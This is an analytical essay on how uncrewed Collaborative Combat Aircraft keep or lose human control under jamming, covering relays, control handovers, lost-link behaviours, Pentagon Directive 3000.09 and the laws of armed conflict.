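Directional antennas gain more than that in the right geometry, and a narrow beam is harder for the enemy to detect. But they add equipment to an aircraft that the Air Force wants to keep cheap, and the system has to track where to point each antenna. If a CCA turns sharply during a jamming attack, its wing may block the beam, and the fighter may have moved by the time the wing is out of the way. A pilot directing eight CCA needs several beams, or one beam that points at each aircraft in turn.

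A relay can give the CCA a signal source that is closer and in a better direction. In the earlier case, the pilot was 150 km from the CCA and the jammer was 100 km away in the same direction. A relay 30 km from the CCA on the opposite side, transmitting with the same power as the fighter, gains 14 dB from the shorter distance. The CCA can also point its antenna away from the jammer, which gains another 25 dB. The relay's signal is then about 5 dB stronger than the jamming, whereas the fighter's was 33 dB weaker. The fighter still has to reach the relay, but it may have a clear path to it.

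In 2020, the Air Force put a communications gateway on an XQ-58A to translate between the incompatible stealthy datalinks on the F-22 and F-35. The test met nine of its 18 objectives, according to The War Zone's *Stealthy XQ-58 Drone Busts The Networking Logjam Between F-22 And F-35*. This evidence is old and concerns translation rather than jamming, but it suggests that an uncrewed jet can carry the equipment. However, a CCA acting as a relay may have less room for missiles, and the enemy can find it by its transmissions.

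American forces can also attack the jammer, which reveals its position whenever it transmits. But if the nearest missile is on the jammed CCA, the pilot's approval to fire it must first get through the jamming.

Some information can be loaded onto CCA before takeoff, so it doesn't need a datalink during the flight. Hayhurst and colleagues suggest stationing electronic-warfare specialists near the front to update CCA directly instead of through vulnerable links. The aircraft would then take off with more recent data on the enemy's signals. But the specialists would have to work within range of Chinese missiles, and their data would start to go out of date as soon as the aircraft left.

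### Handing the CCA to somebody else

If one operator can't reach the CCA, another might be able to from a second fighter, a radar aircraft or a satellite terminal on the ground. The services eventually want to pass control of their CCA back and forth seamlessly, as Trevithick and Altman report, so a Navy pilot might one day take over an Air Force aircraft. The Air Force and the Ohio Air National Guard have field-tested a Portable Command and Control Enclave for CCA, according to a DefenseScoop photo caption. The photo shows people with laptops, but it's unclear from the caption whether they could take over an aircraft during a fight.

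In a handover, the old operator offers control, the new one accepts, the CCA confirms the change and the old operator releases control. Jamming can block any of these messages. If the CCA accepts the new operator but its confirmation to the old one is lost, two people may believe they are in charge. If the old operator releases control before the new one has a working link, nobody is in control. Under the safest rule, the old operator would keep control until the CCA has confirmed the new one, and the CCA would accept orders from only one person at a time.

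That rule fails if the fighter has been destroyed, because the old operator can't offer anything. Commanders could list the permitted successors before take-off and let the CCA accept one of them after a set period of silence. This would keep a person in charge more often, but it would also give an enemy who had captured the right equipment and codes another way to gain access. It might also take control from a pilot who was only staying quiet.

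The new operator also needs to know what the old one knew. If the first pilot marked three contacts for attack and then saw that one was probably friendly, a list of targets alone would omit that doubt. Sending the reasons as well takes more time and bandwidth, which are scarce under jamming. The second operator could cancel every earlier approval and start again, which would be safer but might lose the chances to fire that the handover was meant to save.

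A handover should probably begin while the old link still works, even if nobody is sure yet that it is necessary. The Air Force would then need good estimates of when a link is about to fail, which would have to come from trials.

### What the big exercises tested

Two large exercises in 2026 put CCA-type aircraft with crewed fighters. Neither has produced a public result for a CCA link under jamming.

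The first, Valiant Shield, took place in the Pacific from June 22 to July 1 and included Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat. The stated aim was to improve tactics for crewed and uncrewed aircraft working together. Before the exercise, DVIDS, the US military's media site, published the release *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (2026), which listed missions to defend against and attack enemy aircraft. It also said that officials would study how the MQ-28 helps crewed aircraft survive "in contested environments", and that a human would remain in the loop for all critical decisions. Contested environments usually include jamming, but the release didn't mention it.

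AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* lists the EA-18G, the Navy's jamming aircraft, among the other aircraft in the exercise. The organisers therefore had the means to jam the MQ-28's link, though nobody has said publicly that they did. The lessons Boeing described afterwards concerned deployment, maintenance and operating from scattered airfields. D'Urso (2026), in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield*, also reports a trial of forward arming and refuelling and the joint flight of the F-15EX and MQ-28.

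Portal Obronny's *Myśliwiec F-15EX Eagle II i dron Ghost Bat razem na Pacyfiku* (2026) notes that Pacific Air Forces did not disclose whether the F-15EX crew directed the MQ-28 at all during that flight. Photographs of the two aircraft side by side can't show whether the crew controlled the drone from the cockpit.

The Emerald Flag exercise in December is more relevant because it usually focuses on networks and command and control. Lt. Col. Lyndon Bartlett, director of operations for the Air Force's experimental CCA unit, said in September that it would include the first live demonstration of a complete CCA chain of events. The technical questions he raised include "does the radio work properly?" and whether the button he pushes to say "target" works, according to Trevithick and Altman.

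Those questions are sensible for a first exercise, because testers can't learn much from jamming a radio until it works in ordinary conditions, and Bartlett warned that the CCA part would be small. When Trevithick and Altman wrote on December 3, the aircraft had only just arrived, so there were no results. The published aims don't mention jamming the CCA link, although an exercise about networks would be a natural place to try it.

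If the Air Force does try it, the useful figures would be how often approvals arrived, how late they were and how much evidence reached the pilot beforehand. Saying the link "performed well" would mean little without the positions of the aircraft and the jammer, because in the worked example the same radio goes from 15 dB ahead to 33 dB behind when they move.

The Air Force has good reasons to keep such figures secret. DVIDS's *The limit does not exist* describes Virtual Black Flag, a March 2026 exercise that used simulators to practise jamming and the disruption of communications. A participant said that simulation let them include these effects without "expending exploitable capabilities", which presumably means without letting an enemy observe and copy them. The article doesn't mention CCA, but if the Air Force tests CCA links in the same way, it could learn a great deal about jamming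 without emitting signals that outsiders could pick up, so the lack of public results is weak evidence that nobody has done the tests.

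## What the aircraft does when contact is lost

A CCA needs instructions for what to do when it loses contact with its pilot. Crews of older remotely piloted aircraft, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, usually load a route in advance. If the link breaks, the autopilot typically flies to a safe area, circles while the crew tries to reconnect, and eventually heads home. Jamming a Reaper's satellite link wouldn't crash the aircraft but could stop its crew from watching an area, according to Mobility Engineering's *How AI And Supervised Autonomy Will Change Combat*, an undated article that gives the view of the Reaper's maker. It would also stop an attack, because the crew fires the weapons.

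Flying a planned route after losing contact suits an aircraft that can do little without its crew. A CCA's software is supposed to continue a tactical task by itself, which gives the Air Force more options, including some that involve missiles.

### From flying home to choosing targets

At least seven responses are possible. Flying home gives the aircraft the least authority, since the CCA fires nothing and nobody has to approve a shot, but it lets an enemy remove missiles from the fight by jamming alone. The middle of the Taiwan Strait is about 50 minutes from Kadena at the Fury's top speed, so a CCA that turns back there because of five minutes of jamming is gone for at least 100 minutes, plus refueling time. The return is also risky because a base on alert could mistake an approaching uncrewed jet with a dead radio for a threat, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado.

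Holding at a set point keeps the CCA close in case the link recovers. With the official combat radius of 700 miles, a CCA from Kadena could fly to the strait and back with about 340 miles to spare, perhaps enough to circle for half an hour to an hour. It fires nothing during that time and is an easy target because it is flying in circles.

The CCA could also rejoin the fighter. Being closer would strengthen the pilot's signal, but the CCA has to know where the pilot is. A fighter flying ten miles a minute could be anywhere within 100 miles of its last reported position after ten minutes. A meeting point set before take-off would help. However, the CCA again fires nothing, and it takes its sensors and missiles away from the front. An enemy might also follow it to the pilot.

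If the CCA continues its task with its missiles locked, it stays forward as a sensor, jammer or decoy but can't shoot back when attacked. It also loses its value as a decoy once Chinese pilots learn that a jammed CCA never fires, because they can then ignore it. That is a legitimate reason for the Air Force to keep its lost-link rules secret.

If the aircraft can attack a target the pilot chose before contact was lost, it can still take the most urgent shot. A person has approved that target, but the information behind the approval keeps getting older, and the pilot can't cancel the order. Once the target is destroyed or gone, any remaining missiles go unused.

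A CCA that attacks any target meeting set conditions can keep firing until the conditions expire or it runs out of missiles. A person has approved a description of the targets, such as any fighter that crosses a certain line from the west before six o'clock without answering an IFF query, but not the particular aircraft that each missile hits. The main military drawback is the danger to friendly aircraft that fit the description.

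Finally, the CCA could choose targets freely. No person would have approved the shot, except in the weak sense of having sent the aircraft. This option gives up no firepower in theory, but it depends on reliable identification, which no public CCA test has shown. If the software mistook decoys for real targets, the aircraft could waste both its missiles on them.

A real CCA would probably work through several of these behaviours on a timer. It might carry on as before for ten seconds, spend the next minute finishing an attack on a marked target, retreat to a holding point for twenty minutes and then go home. The time limits matter about as much as the behaviours. If the enemy learns that the CCA breaks off after ten seconds without contact, it can force the aircraft to do so by jamming the datalink for eleven seconds.

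### Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 governs which of these actions a weapon may take. Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

The Department of Defense's rewritten *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to attack only "individual targets or specific target groups" that an operator has chosen. Its software may still find, track and identify possible targets, rank the chosen ones and time the shot.

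The test is therefore who picks the target, and a person doesn't have to approve each missile.

Under the directive, a weapon that picks targets by itself unless a person vetoes them is autonomous, even though it has a human on the loop. Military writers don't always use the words this way. *Autonomous Functions of Unmanned Aircraft with Artificial Intelligence* (Hetherington, 2021), a thesis by an Air Force major, recommends "semi-autonomous human on the loop technologies". A weapon of that kind meets the directive's definition of semi-autonomous only if the person also chooses the targets.

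### The rule on lost communications

The Department of Defense's original directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to plan for "degraded or lost communications". They had to ensure that the system then "does not autonomously select and engage individual targets or specific target groups" that an authorised human operator had not already selected.

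A weapon that didn't fit the rule could in principle still be allowed, but it needed special approval from three senior officials.

The 2023 version drops that rule without explanation. The directive grew from 15 pages to 24 and gained a flowchart, but no major new limits, according to Breaking Defense (2023). In the Department of Defense's *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023), an official describes the rewrite as a clarification, and nobody presented it as a loosening. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) notes that the new definition of an autonomous weapon also omits the word "human" before "operator", but this matters little because the directive defines an operator as a person.

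The drafters may have thought the lost-communications rule was redundant. A CCA that picks its own targets after losing contact is by definition an autonomous weapon, whatever it does while the link works. The 2023 text requires senior approval for any system with an autonomous mode, with a few exemptions. On that reading, the text still implies the old rule.

However, the 2023 directive turned a specific prohibition into a matter of degree. The 2012 rule covered what the system does, so an engineer could test it by cutting the link and watching. The 2023 definition depends on what the system is intended to do, so a jammed CCA that attacks a new target because of a software fault may still count as semi-autonomous. The directive treats such an attack as a failure and lists jamming among the possible causes. It requires designers to reduce the risk of unintended attacks to "acceptable levels",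 but adds that this doesn't mean removing all risk by never engaging targets.

Another requirement in the 2023 text partly fills the gap. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match what its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get more input from the operator. A CCA without a link can't get that input, so it has to stop. But this only helps if somebody set limits on time and area, and if those limits were reasonably tight.

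The 2023 text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and a review every year after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes one aim as ensuring that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. No published revision had come to light by early December 2026, though the Pentagon could have issued one without releasing it.

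The update could restore the lost-communications rule or remove what is left of it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the department to make AI vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the order implied that the Pentagon would reassess its earlier restraints. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth in June that he worried a rushed update might shorten testing or limit human judgment. Neither the article nor the letter shows what the new text contains.

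### Human judgment, senior review and the waiver

Both versions require weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Neither defines "appropriate", so officials decide how much judgment a given weapon needs, and at what stage. The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot, because the same directive sets out how to get an autonomous weapon approved.

Under wording added in 2023, reviewers check that a design allows human judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". If planning counts, a commander could make some of the required judgments hours before the CCA takes off.

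The review itself happens twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff all have to approve the weapon. Before it enters service, the under secretary for acquisition takes the research chief's place and the three decide again. They check, among other things:

- that the weapon keeps to limits of time and place
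- that its design accounts for risks to anyone who isn't a target
- that testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including enemy action
- that lawyers have reviewed it
- that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves.

For a CCA that can fire without contact, the autonomous weapon review's check on enemy action should include trials under jamming and deception. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) found that the Pentagon does not discuss which weapons have gone through the review, so the public can't tell whether such trials happen.

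In cases of "urgent military need", the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, and any one of four officials may request the waiver. The 2012 text named three officials and joined them with "and", as if they had to ask together. It also excluded the legal review from the waiver. The 2023 waiver paragraph has no such exception, but a separate part of the directive requires legal reviews, and the waiver doesn't cover that part or the requirement for human judgment.

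A waiver removes the senior review but leaves the standards in place. Some checks from outside the programme also remain. For example, the Pentagon's director of operational testing still evaluates whether weapons under that office's oversight have met the testing standards. But the three senior officials would no longer have to confirm, before the weapon enters service, that it allows appropriate human judgment. A war over Taiwan would almost certainly create an urgent need, and neither version puts an end date on a waiver. Draft congressional text collected by the Emerging Technology Observatory would require the Pentagon to report each waiver within 30 days, with its rationale and expected duration, but the air battle could be over by then.

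### Where the permitted range ends

The table applies the 2023 text to the seven behaviours.

| Behaviour without contact | What a person has approved | Position under the directive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fly home, hold or rejoin the fighter | No shot takes place | No senior review |
| Continue without weapons | No shot takes place | No senior review |
| Attack a target already chosen | That target | Semi-autonomous, so no senior review |
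| Attack any target that meets set conditions | A description | Autonomous, so senior review or a waiver |
| Choose targets freely | Nothing specific | Autonomous, and hard to approve at all |

Without special approval, the aircraft may attack only a target that a person has already chosen. With approval, it may also attack targets that meet set conditions. An aircraft free to choose its own targets, with no limits on time or place, would probably fail the review, which requires such limits. A waiver wouldn't help, because the general requirements, which it doesn't cover, include the same limits.

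The 2023 text distinguishes a chosen target from a set of conditions more clearly than the 2012 text, which used the term "specific target group" without defining it. The 2023 text gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example and excludes any general class or type. A pilot can therefore select the four jets now crossing the strait and leave the CCA to attack them. An order to attack any J-16 (a Chinese fighter) describes a type, so a CCA that carries it out is acting as an autonomous weapon.

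One exemption lets an autonomous system use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment without the senior review. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example, so a CCA out of contact could apparently decide by itself to jam an enemy radar.

The 2023 version also added an exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles and extended an older one for defending crewed platforms to cover "networked" defence. A CCA that shot down missiles aimed at itself or at the F-22 might qualify. But both exemptions require an operator who can step in and end the engagement, even after a weapon system failure, and the directive's definition of failure includes jamming. So a CCA that keeps defending itself after the pilot can no longer stop it seems not to qualify. Pentagon lawyers might read the directive more generously, especially if the CCA was shooting only at missiles.

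A commander in the Pacific can't simply switch a CCA to a more permissive setting, because the directive makes combatant commanders responsible for ensuring that nobody uses or modifies a weapon beyond its approval. When software is updated after operational testing, engineers have to test each new "operating state", roughly each new condition the system can be in. A change to how the system moves between states may require a test of the whole aircraft, and a lost-link rule is a set of such moves. The generals hoped in 2022 to test other behaviour between the first flight of the morning and the first of the night, but it would be difficult to test a lost-link rule properly in that time.

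The intent test leaves a larger loophole. Some weapons that can operate fully autonomously count as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The Air Force could in theory buy CCA software that can choose targets, declare that it doesn't intend to use that ability and avoid the senior review. The directive would then limit the crew's orders, but the aircraft could still choose targets.

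### A target that disappears and comes back

Suppose a pilot marks an enemy fighter, the link fails, and the fighter dives out of the CCA's view. Three minutes later the CCA detects an aircraft nearby. Whether the CCA may fire depends on whether this is the same aircraft, which its software has to determine without the pilot's input.

At ten miles a minute, an aircraft could be anywhere in a circle of about 310 square miles after one minute, and about 2,800 after three. If there is one other aircraft per 1,000 square miles (an invented figure), the larger circle would contain nearly three. Height limits, turning limits and a recognisable radar signal would narrow the search, but an enemy who breaks away after being marked is likely to switch off the radar too.

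The directive can be read two ways when a CCA finds a marked target again. This looks like ordinary tracking, since semi-autonomous software is allowed to acquire, track and identify possible targets. But the 2023 text defines target selection as "the identification of an individual target" or a specific group for engagement, so the CCA is arguably selecting a target when it decides that the new contact is the aircraft the pilot meant. The 2012 definition referred instead to a "determination" that the target would be attacked, which made it easier to argue that the pilot had made the determination and the software was only carrying it out.

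The directive classes a homing missile that locks on after launch as semi-autonomous if crews use it in a way that maximises the chance that its seeker will see only the selected target. It thus accepts some risk of hitting the wrong aircraft, as long as people have worked to keep that risk small. A CCA could meet that standard after a two-second gap in tracking, but not after a three-minute gap in a busy sky, unless it had some independent way to recognise the target.

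Engineers could make the pilot's choice of target expire once the aircraft has lost track of that target for a fixed time. An enemy could then escape by hiding for that long, which is a real drawback, but a smaller one than firing at whoever appears next.

### A formation that changes

A "specific target group" can become ambiguous even if the CCA never loses sight of it. For example, a pilot might select a flight of four enemy jets, and after the link fails, two more aircraft join the flight and one of the original four leaves. The directive allows the CCA to attack "a particular flight", but doesn't specify whether that means the four aircraft the pilot selected or the five now in it.

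If the software treats the group as a list of four tracks, the newcomers are off limits and the jet that left is still a target. If it treats the group as everything flying within, say, five miles of the leader, it adds members by itself, and one of them could be an American fighter that has closed in to attack. The doubt raised in Just Security about whether the Pentagon's categories can handle different kinds of target groups seems justified here.

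The list is the safer design, and it fits the definition better because the pilot chose everything on it. However, two aircraft flying very close together can look like one on radar, so the pilot may mark a single contact that later splits in two. A cautious CCA would drop both from the list, and an enemy who discovered that would fly in tight pairs. If the link were working, the pilot could decide what to do about both aircraft in seconds.

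### What is public about CCA

Public statements about the FQ-42 and FQ-44 do not describe what either aircraft is programmed to do when it loses its link. When the U.S. Air Force announced the first missile shot, it did not mention weapons safeties, but it called CCA "semi-autonomous systems". Under the directive's definition, a semi-autonomous CCA would attack only targets an operator had selected, with or without a link. The Air Force would be committing to that limit if its press office meant the term in the official sense, but people also use it for anything partly automatic.

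The companies have been vague on the same point. In its article, the Reaper's maker says that new uncrewed aircraft don't need a constant connection and that only a human authorises weapons, but it doesn't address what happens when that human is out of reach. Bradley claims that Hivemind works when the datalink is lost, but doesn't mention weapons release.

The directive requires the aircraft to have safeties and protection against tampering. One possible design powers the launcher only while valid messages arrive from the operator, so the missiles disarm within seconds of losing contact. That would prevent every shot without contact, including one at a target the pilot had just chosen. Another design would leave the launcher armed until an approval expires. The Air Force hasn't said which it prefers, how long a silence counts as a lost link, or whether a pilot can change the setting in flight.

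## Approval given before contact is lost

A CCA that fires after losing contact may still be acting on approval a person gave earlier. Advance authorisation is approval given before the engagement for any target that meets stated conditions of place, time and type. It is the most likely basis for saying that a human approved a shot no human saw, and Gen. White's phrase "pilot-defined parameters" could include it. How reasonable that claim would be depends on the conditions.

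### Setting the limits

While the link still works, a pilot might authorize a CCA to fire one missile between 14:00 and 14:20 at any fighter that enters a certain block of sky from the west. The CCA may fire only if the fighter's radar echo matches a Chinese type and the fighter doesn't answer any identification query. This order limits the area, time, type of target and number of shots, but it also needs conditions that cancel it early.

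Drawing a box on a map does not fully define the area. A missile fired at a target just inside the edge may follow it across the boundary, so the order has to specify whether the target must be inside at launch or at impact. The CCA also needs an accurate position estimate. An enemy who jams the datalink may also interfere with satellite navigation, and a false signal that shifted the CCA's position estimate by 20 km would shift the box by 20 km. The aircraft's motion sensors would reveal a sudden jump, but a slow drift is harder to detect.

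Capping the number of shots limits the damage from a badly written target description. But CCA that have lost contact with each other can't keep a joint count of shots fired, so the pilot has to divide the cap among them beforehand. If eight CCA may fire no more than four missiles in total, the pilot might give one shot each to four aircraft. The other four then can't fire, even if the targets appear in front of them.

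The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, recommends similar limits for any weapon that picks its own targets. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) calls for restrictions on target type, duration, area and number of engagements, and for using such weapons only where no civilians are present.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes that a weapon should lose permission to fire as soon as the evidence behind that permission fails, and regain it slowly. For example, jamming might blind a CCA's radar for thirty seconds, after which the radar gets one clean reading. If that reading restored the approval, an enemy could switch the CCA's authority on and off with short bursts of jamming. Oktenli would wait for the good readings to persist, for independent evidence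 to confirm them, or for an operator to renew the approval.

He would also tie each permission to the target track, navigation fix and software version that justified it, so that a change in any of them cancels the permission. The article is an opinion piece without test data, but testers could check the idea fairly easily by jamming an aircraft and plotting what its software would let it do from second to second.

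### From a missile to an aircraft

The argument for calling such a shot human-authorised goes roughly like this:

1. A pilot may approve a missile that guides itself after launch.
2. A person's approval therefore need not last until impact.
3. An approved CCA with set limits differs from that missile only in duration and distance.
4. A shot by that CCA is therefore human-authorised.

The table sets out five cases, from the least controversial to the most.

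| Case | Who or what picks the individual target | Gap between approval and the shot | Can a person stop it during the gap? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An AIM-120 fired from a fighter | The pilot | Almost none | There is almost no gap |
| A ship's automatic air defence | The software | As long as the crew leaves it switched on | Yes |
| A loitering munition hunting radars | The software | Hours | Depends on the model |
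| A CCA sent against one identified aircraft | The pilot | Minutes | Not if the link is down |
| A CCA sent to clear an area for an hour | The software | Up to an hour | Not if the link is down |

Hardly anyone objects to a pilot firing an AIM-120, although the missile's own radar finds the target at the end of the flight and the pilot may be unable to call it back. The ICRC doesn't treat a weapon as autonomous merely because it locks on to a target that somebody has already chosen. The AIM-120 shows that the pilot's approval need not last until impact, but the pilot does still approve of the attack at launch. A jammed CCA would rely on approval given before it lost contact, which the pilot might no longer give by the time the aircraft fires.

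This gap matters because a missile in flight can do little except carry on, while a CCA that hasn't fired can still wait, look again or take its missiles home. The missile analogy therefore doesn't justify leaving that choice to software.

A defender of the argument could reply that the CCA itself is the missile, and that the pilot "launches" it by sending it forward. This is coherent, but it doesn't fit Jobe's comparison of a CCA to an extension of the pilot's weapons bay, because the pilot has to command the launch of a missile in the bay. It also fits badly with the Air Force's promise, which is about the decision to release a weapon from the CCA, not the decision to send the aircraft. Hetherington gives priority to full autonomy for munitions, but to semi-autonomy with a human on the loop for aircraft. He was partly asking what the military could field by 2035, so this isn't purely a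 judgement about authority.

A ship's automatic air defence, such as the Phalanx gun, attacks anything that fits a description. Few innocent aircraft fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile, and the gun has a short range, so it is fairly unlikely to attack one by mistake. Hayhurst and colleagues note that operators can also watch such a system and abort its attack. Jamming doesn't cut them off from the gun, because they are on the same ship. The ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons now in use have a human supervisor who can intervene in real time. A jammed CCA differs in kind from these weapons because it has no such supervisor.

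Loitering munitions, which circle an area until they find a target, give the argument better support. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, cites the Israeli Harpy NG, which attacks enemy radars and can stay up for up to nine hours. Nobody picks the individual radar, so requiring a person to choose every target would rule out weapons that armed forces already use. But radars are unusually convenient targets, because their transmissions reveal their type and ground-based ones move slowly if at all. Someone who approves attacks on radars for nine hours may therefore know more about what will be hit than someone who approves attacks on aircraft for ten minutes.

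The claim about duration and distance is nearly true when a pilot sends a CCA against one identified aircraft. The pilot has picked the target, and the CCA acts as a very long first stage for the missile. If the CCA tracks the target continuously for three minutes and then fires, it seems fair to say that the pilot authorised the shot, on information three minutes old. *Autonomous Drones Will Not Replace Fighter Pilots, They Will Be Their Wingmen* (Moscioni, 2025) quotes DARPA on the same division of labour, in which a human may select and prioritise targets while the software handles manoeuvres and engagement tactics.

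The argument fails for a CCA sent to clear an area for an hour. The pilot has approved a rule and is answerable for approving it, but the software applies that rule to aircraft that may not have taken off when the pilot gave approval. If approving the rule were enough to make each shot human-authorised, every naval mine explosion would be human-authorised too.

Air Force officials have described a much stricter arrangement. At a panel covered in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft From Concept to Combat Readiness*, they said autonomy can help identify threats, but operators still confirm that a target is hostile and authorise the weapon's release. One panellist said his test teams require the software to request permission during flight experiments. An hour-long approval for an area would skip both the operator's check and the request for permission.

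### How quickly the pilot's knowledge decays

Even without the other differences, duration would matter a lot. The circle in which an aircraft could be, as in the earlier example of a marked fighter that dives out of view, has an area of

$A = \pi (vt)^2$

where v is the aircraft's speed and t is the time since the pilot lost track of it. At 300 metres a second, roughly the speed of sound at 10,000 m, the radius grows from 18 km after one minute to 180 km after ten. The area grows a hundredfold, to about 102,000 square kilometres, nearly three times the size of Taiwan.

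Aircraft that enter the patrol area after the link fails matter more to an advance authorisation than any single aircraft. A pilot might know about every aircraft inside a circular patrol area with a radius of 25 km when the link fails. To know which aircraft could be inside ten minutes later, the pilot would also have to know about every aircraft within 205 km of the area's centre. After about 46 minutes, a patrol area in the middle of the Taiwan Strait could contain jets that were parked at Kadena when the link failed.

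The next table adds two invented figures. Friendly jets cross the area at random, four an hour on average, and one in 50 has a dead transponder. If arrivals average r an hour, the chance of at least one in T hours is $1 - e^{-rT}$.

| Time since contact | Distance from which a newcomer could have come | Chance that a friendly jet has entered | Chance that one with a dead transponder has entered |
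| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 43 km from the centre | 6% | 1 in 750 |
| 10 minutes | 205 km | 49% | 1 in 75 |
| 60 minutes | 1,105 km | 98% | 1 in 13 |

At a risk of 1 in 13 per approval, a commander who gave thirty one-hour approvals should expect two or three friendly jets with dead transponders to enter the areas. Whether the CCA fires at them depends on the other conditions.

These figures overstate the problem in one way, because friendly aircraft don't fly at random and commanders can route them around the area. The CCA's sensors also keep working, so its information doesn't go out of date as the pilot's does. By the tenth minute, the shot depends almost entirely on what the software can detect and recognise, and the pilot's approval adds little information about the particular aircraft in front of the CCA.

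### A returning fighter and an airliner

A damaged American fighter returning across the strait with a dead transponder would enter the area from the west, as a Chinese attacker would. If the order covers any fighter that comes from the west and doesn't answer a query, the CCA will fire at the American fighter. The order described earlier also requires the fighter's radar echo to match a Chinese type. Under that order, the CCA won't fire if its software correctly rules out a match or can't get a clear echo.

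The order can require evidence that an aircraft is hostile, or only an absence of evidence that it is friendly. This choice matters most under jamming. Identification replies use different frequencies from the datalink, so jamming the datalink doesn't necessarily block them, but an enemy could jam both. If half the replies failed to get through, about two of the four friendly jets an hour would look like enemies under the looser order. If the radar check wrongly matched one friendly jet in 20 to a Chinese type, also requiring a match would cut this to about one every ten hours. However, the CCA would then not attack any Chinese fighter whose radar echo it couldn't match.

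The pilot might see the damaged jet on the F-22's own radar and recognise it from a voice call, but couldn't prevent the mistake if the order to hold fire didn't reach the CCA.

An airliner at 250 metres a second would cross the same area in a little over three minutes. Airliners don't carry the encrypted military equipment, so they can't answer a military query. The order therefore has to make the CCA check for a civil transponder as well. Civil replies aren't encrypted, so a Chinese fighter could imitate one, and a commander might therefore want to remove the exception.

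If the exception stays and the airliner's transponder works, the CCA holds fire. If the transponder is broken, only the radar check would stop a CCA ordered to fire at anything silent from shooting the airliner down. The pilot could have given the same approval, with the same care, in all these cases. By the test suggested earlier (would the pilot have seen anything different in time to refuse?), an advance authorisation for an area fails for every aircraft that enters after contact is lost. Only the authorisation's conditions, and how well the software applies them, protect those aircraft.

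### The comparison with crewed fighters

Crewed fighters also fly under rules of engagement, which commanders set in advance to specify when a pilot may fire. A pilot whose radio fails may still be allowed to fire under these rules, and the shot is generally considered to have human approval. A supporter of advance authorisation can argue that a shot by a CCA following the same rules should be treated the same way.

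Rules of engagement usually permit a shot without ordering it, so a pilot still decides whether to take it. The pilot may notice that a contact is flying slowly toward a friendly base, or hear a distress call, and hold fire even though every condition for a shot is met. Engineers can program a CCA to look for those signs, but they can't list every sign that something is wrong, and a pilot can react to one that nobody thought of.

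A pilot's ability to reassess a target before firing is a safeguard, but its value is easy to overstate. Beyond visual range, the pilot also relies on symbols on a screen, drawn from much the same kinds of sensors as the CCA's. The F-15 pilots who shot down two Black Hawks over Iraq in 1994 had the opportunity to reassess and still fired. The failure rate of a human pilot's second look is unknown. Public tests of CCA are far from showing that software would make fewer mistakes under the same rules. If it did, the case for requiring a human would have to rest on responsibility or the value of human judgement itself, rather than on accuracy.

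### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

The law of armed conflict places three main duties on anyone planning an attack. Of the treaties, the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions sets out these duties most fully. The United States never ratified it but accepts similar duties under customary law.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Air combat is one of the easier settings in which to follow it. The ICRC lists fighter jets among the objects that are military objectives by nature, whereas a truck may be a lawful target only while soldiers are using it. A Chinese fighter will therefore almost certainly still be a lawful target an hour after a commander approves attacks on Chinese fighters, but recognising one is difficult.

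The ICRC considers it indiscriminate, and therefore unlawful, to set a weapon to attack a type of military vehicle where civilian vehicles could reasonably be expected to trigger it, even if none happens to pass. An order to shoot at every silent aircraft near an open airline route would be much the same. According to the Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*, the Pentagon's updated law of war manual also requires attackers to presume that persons and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise. A missing transponder reply alone seems a weak basis for overcoming that presumption if airliners may be nearby.

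The law gives much less protection to the damaged American fighter. Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence "against the adversary", and the rule of distinction mainly protects civilians, so shooting down one's own aircraft by mistake usually doesn't breach it. In a war in the strait, friendly jets may well be the more likely victims, so a CCA order could pass a legal review and still be too dangerous to use.

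Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. A missile that hits an enemy fighter over open water will rarely hurt anyone else, although wreckage could fall on a ship or a town. The military advantage can change within the hour. If the two sides agreed to a ceasefire at 14:10, a CCA that had lost contact at 14:05 could still fire at 14:15, when the shot might do great harm and bring no advantage.

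The duty to take precautions is the hardest to meet without a link. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify their targets, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. In the example of the F-22's radar picture, if the aircraft were an airliner, the pilot would see the mistake but couldn't pass that information to the CCA, which alone could cancel the shot.

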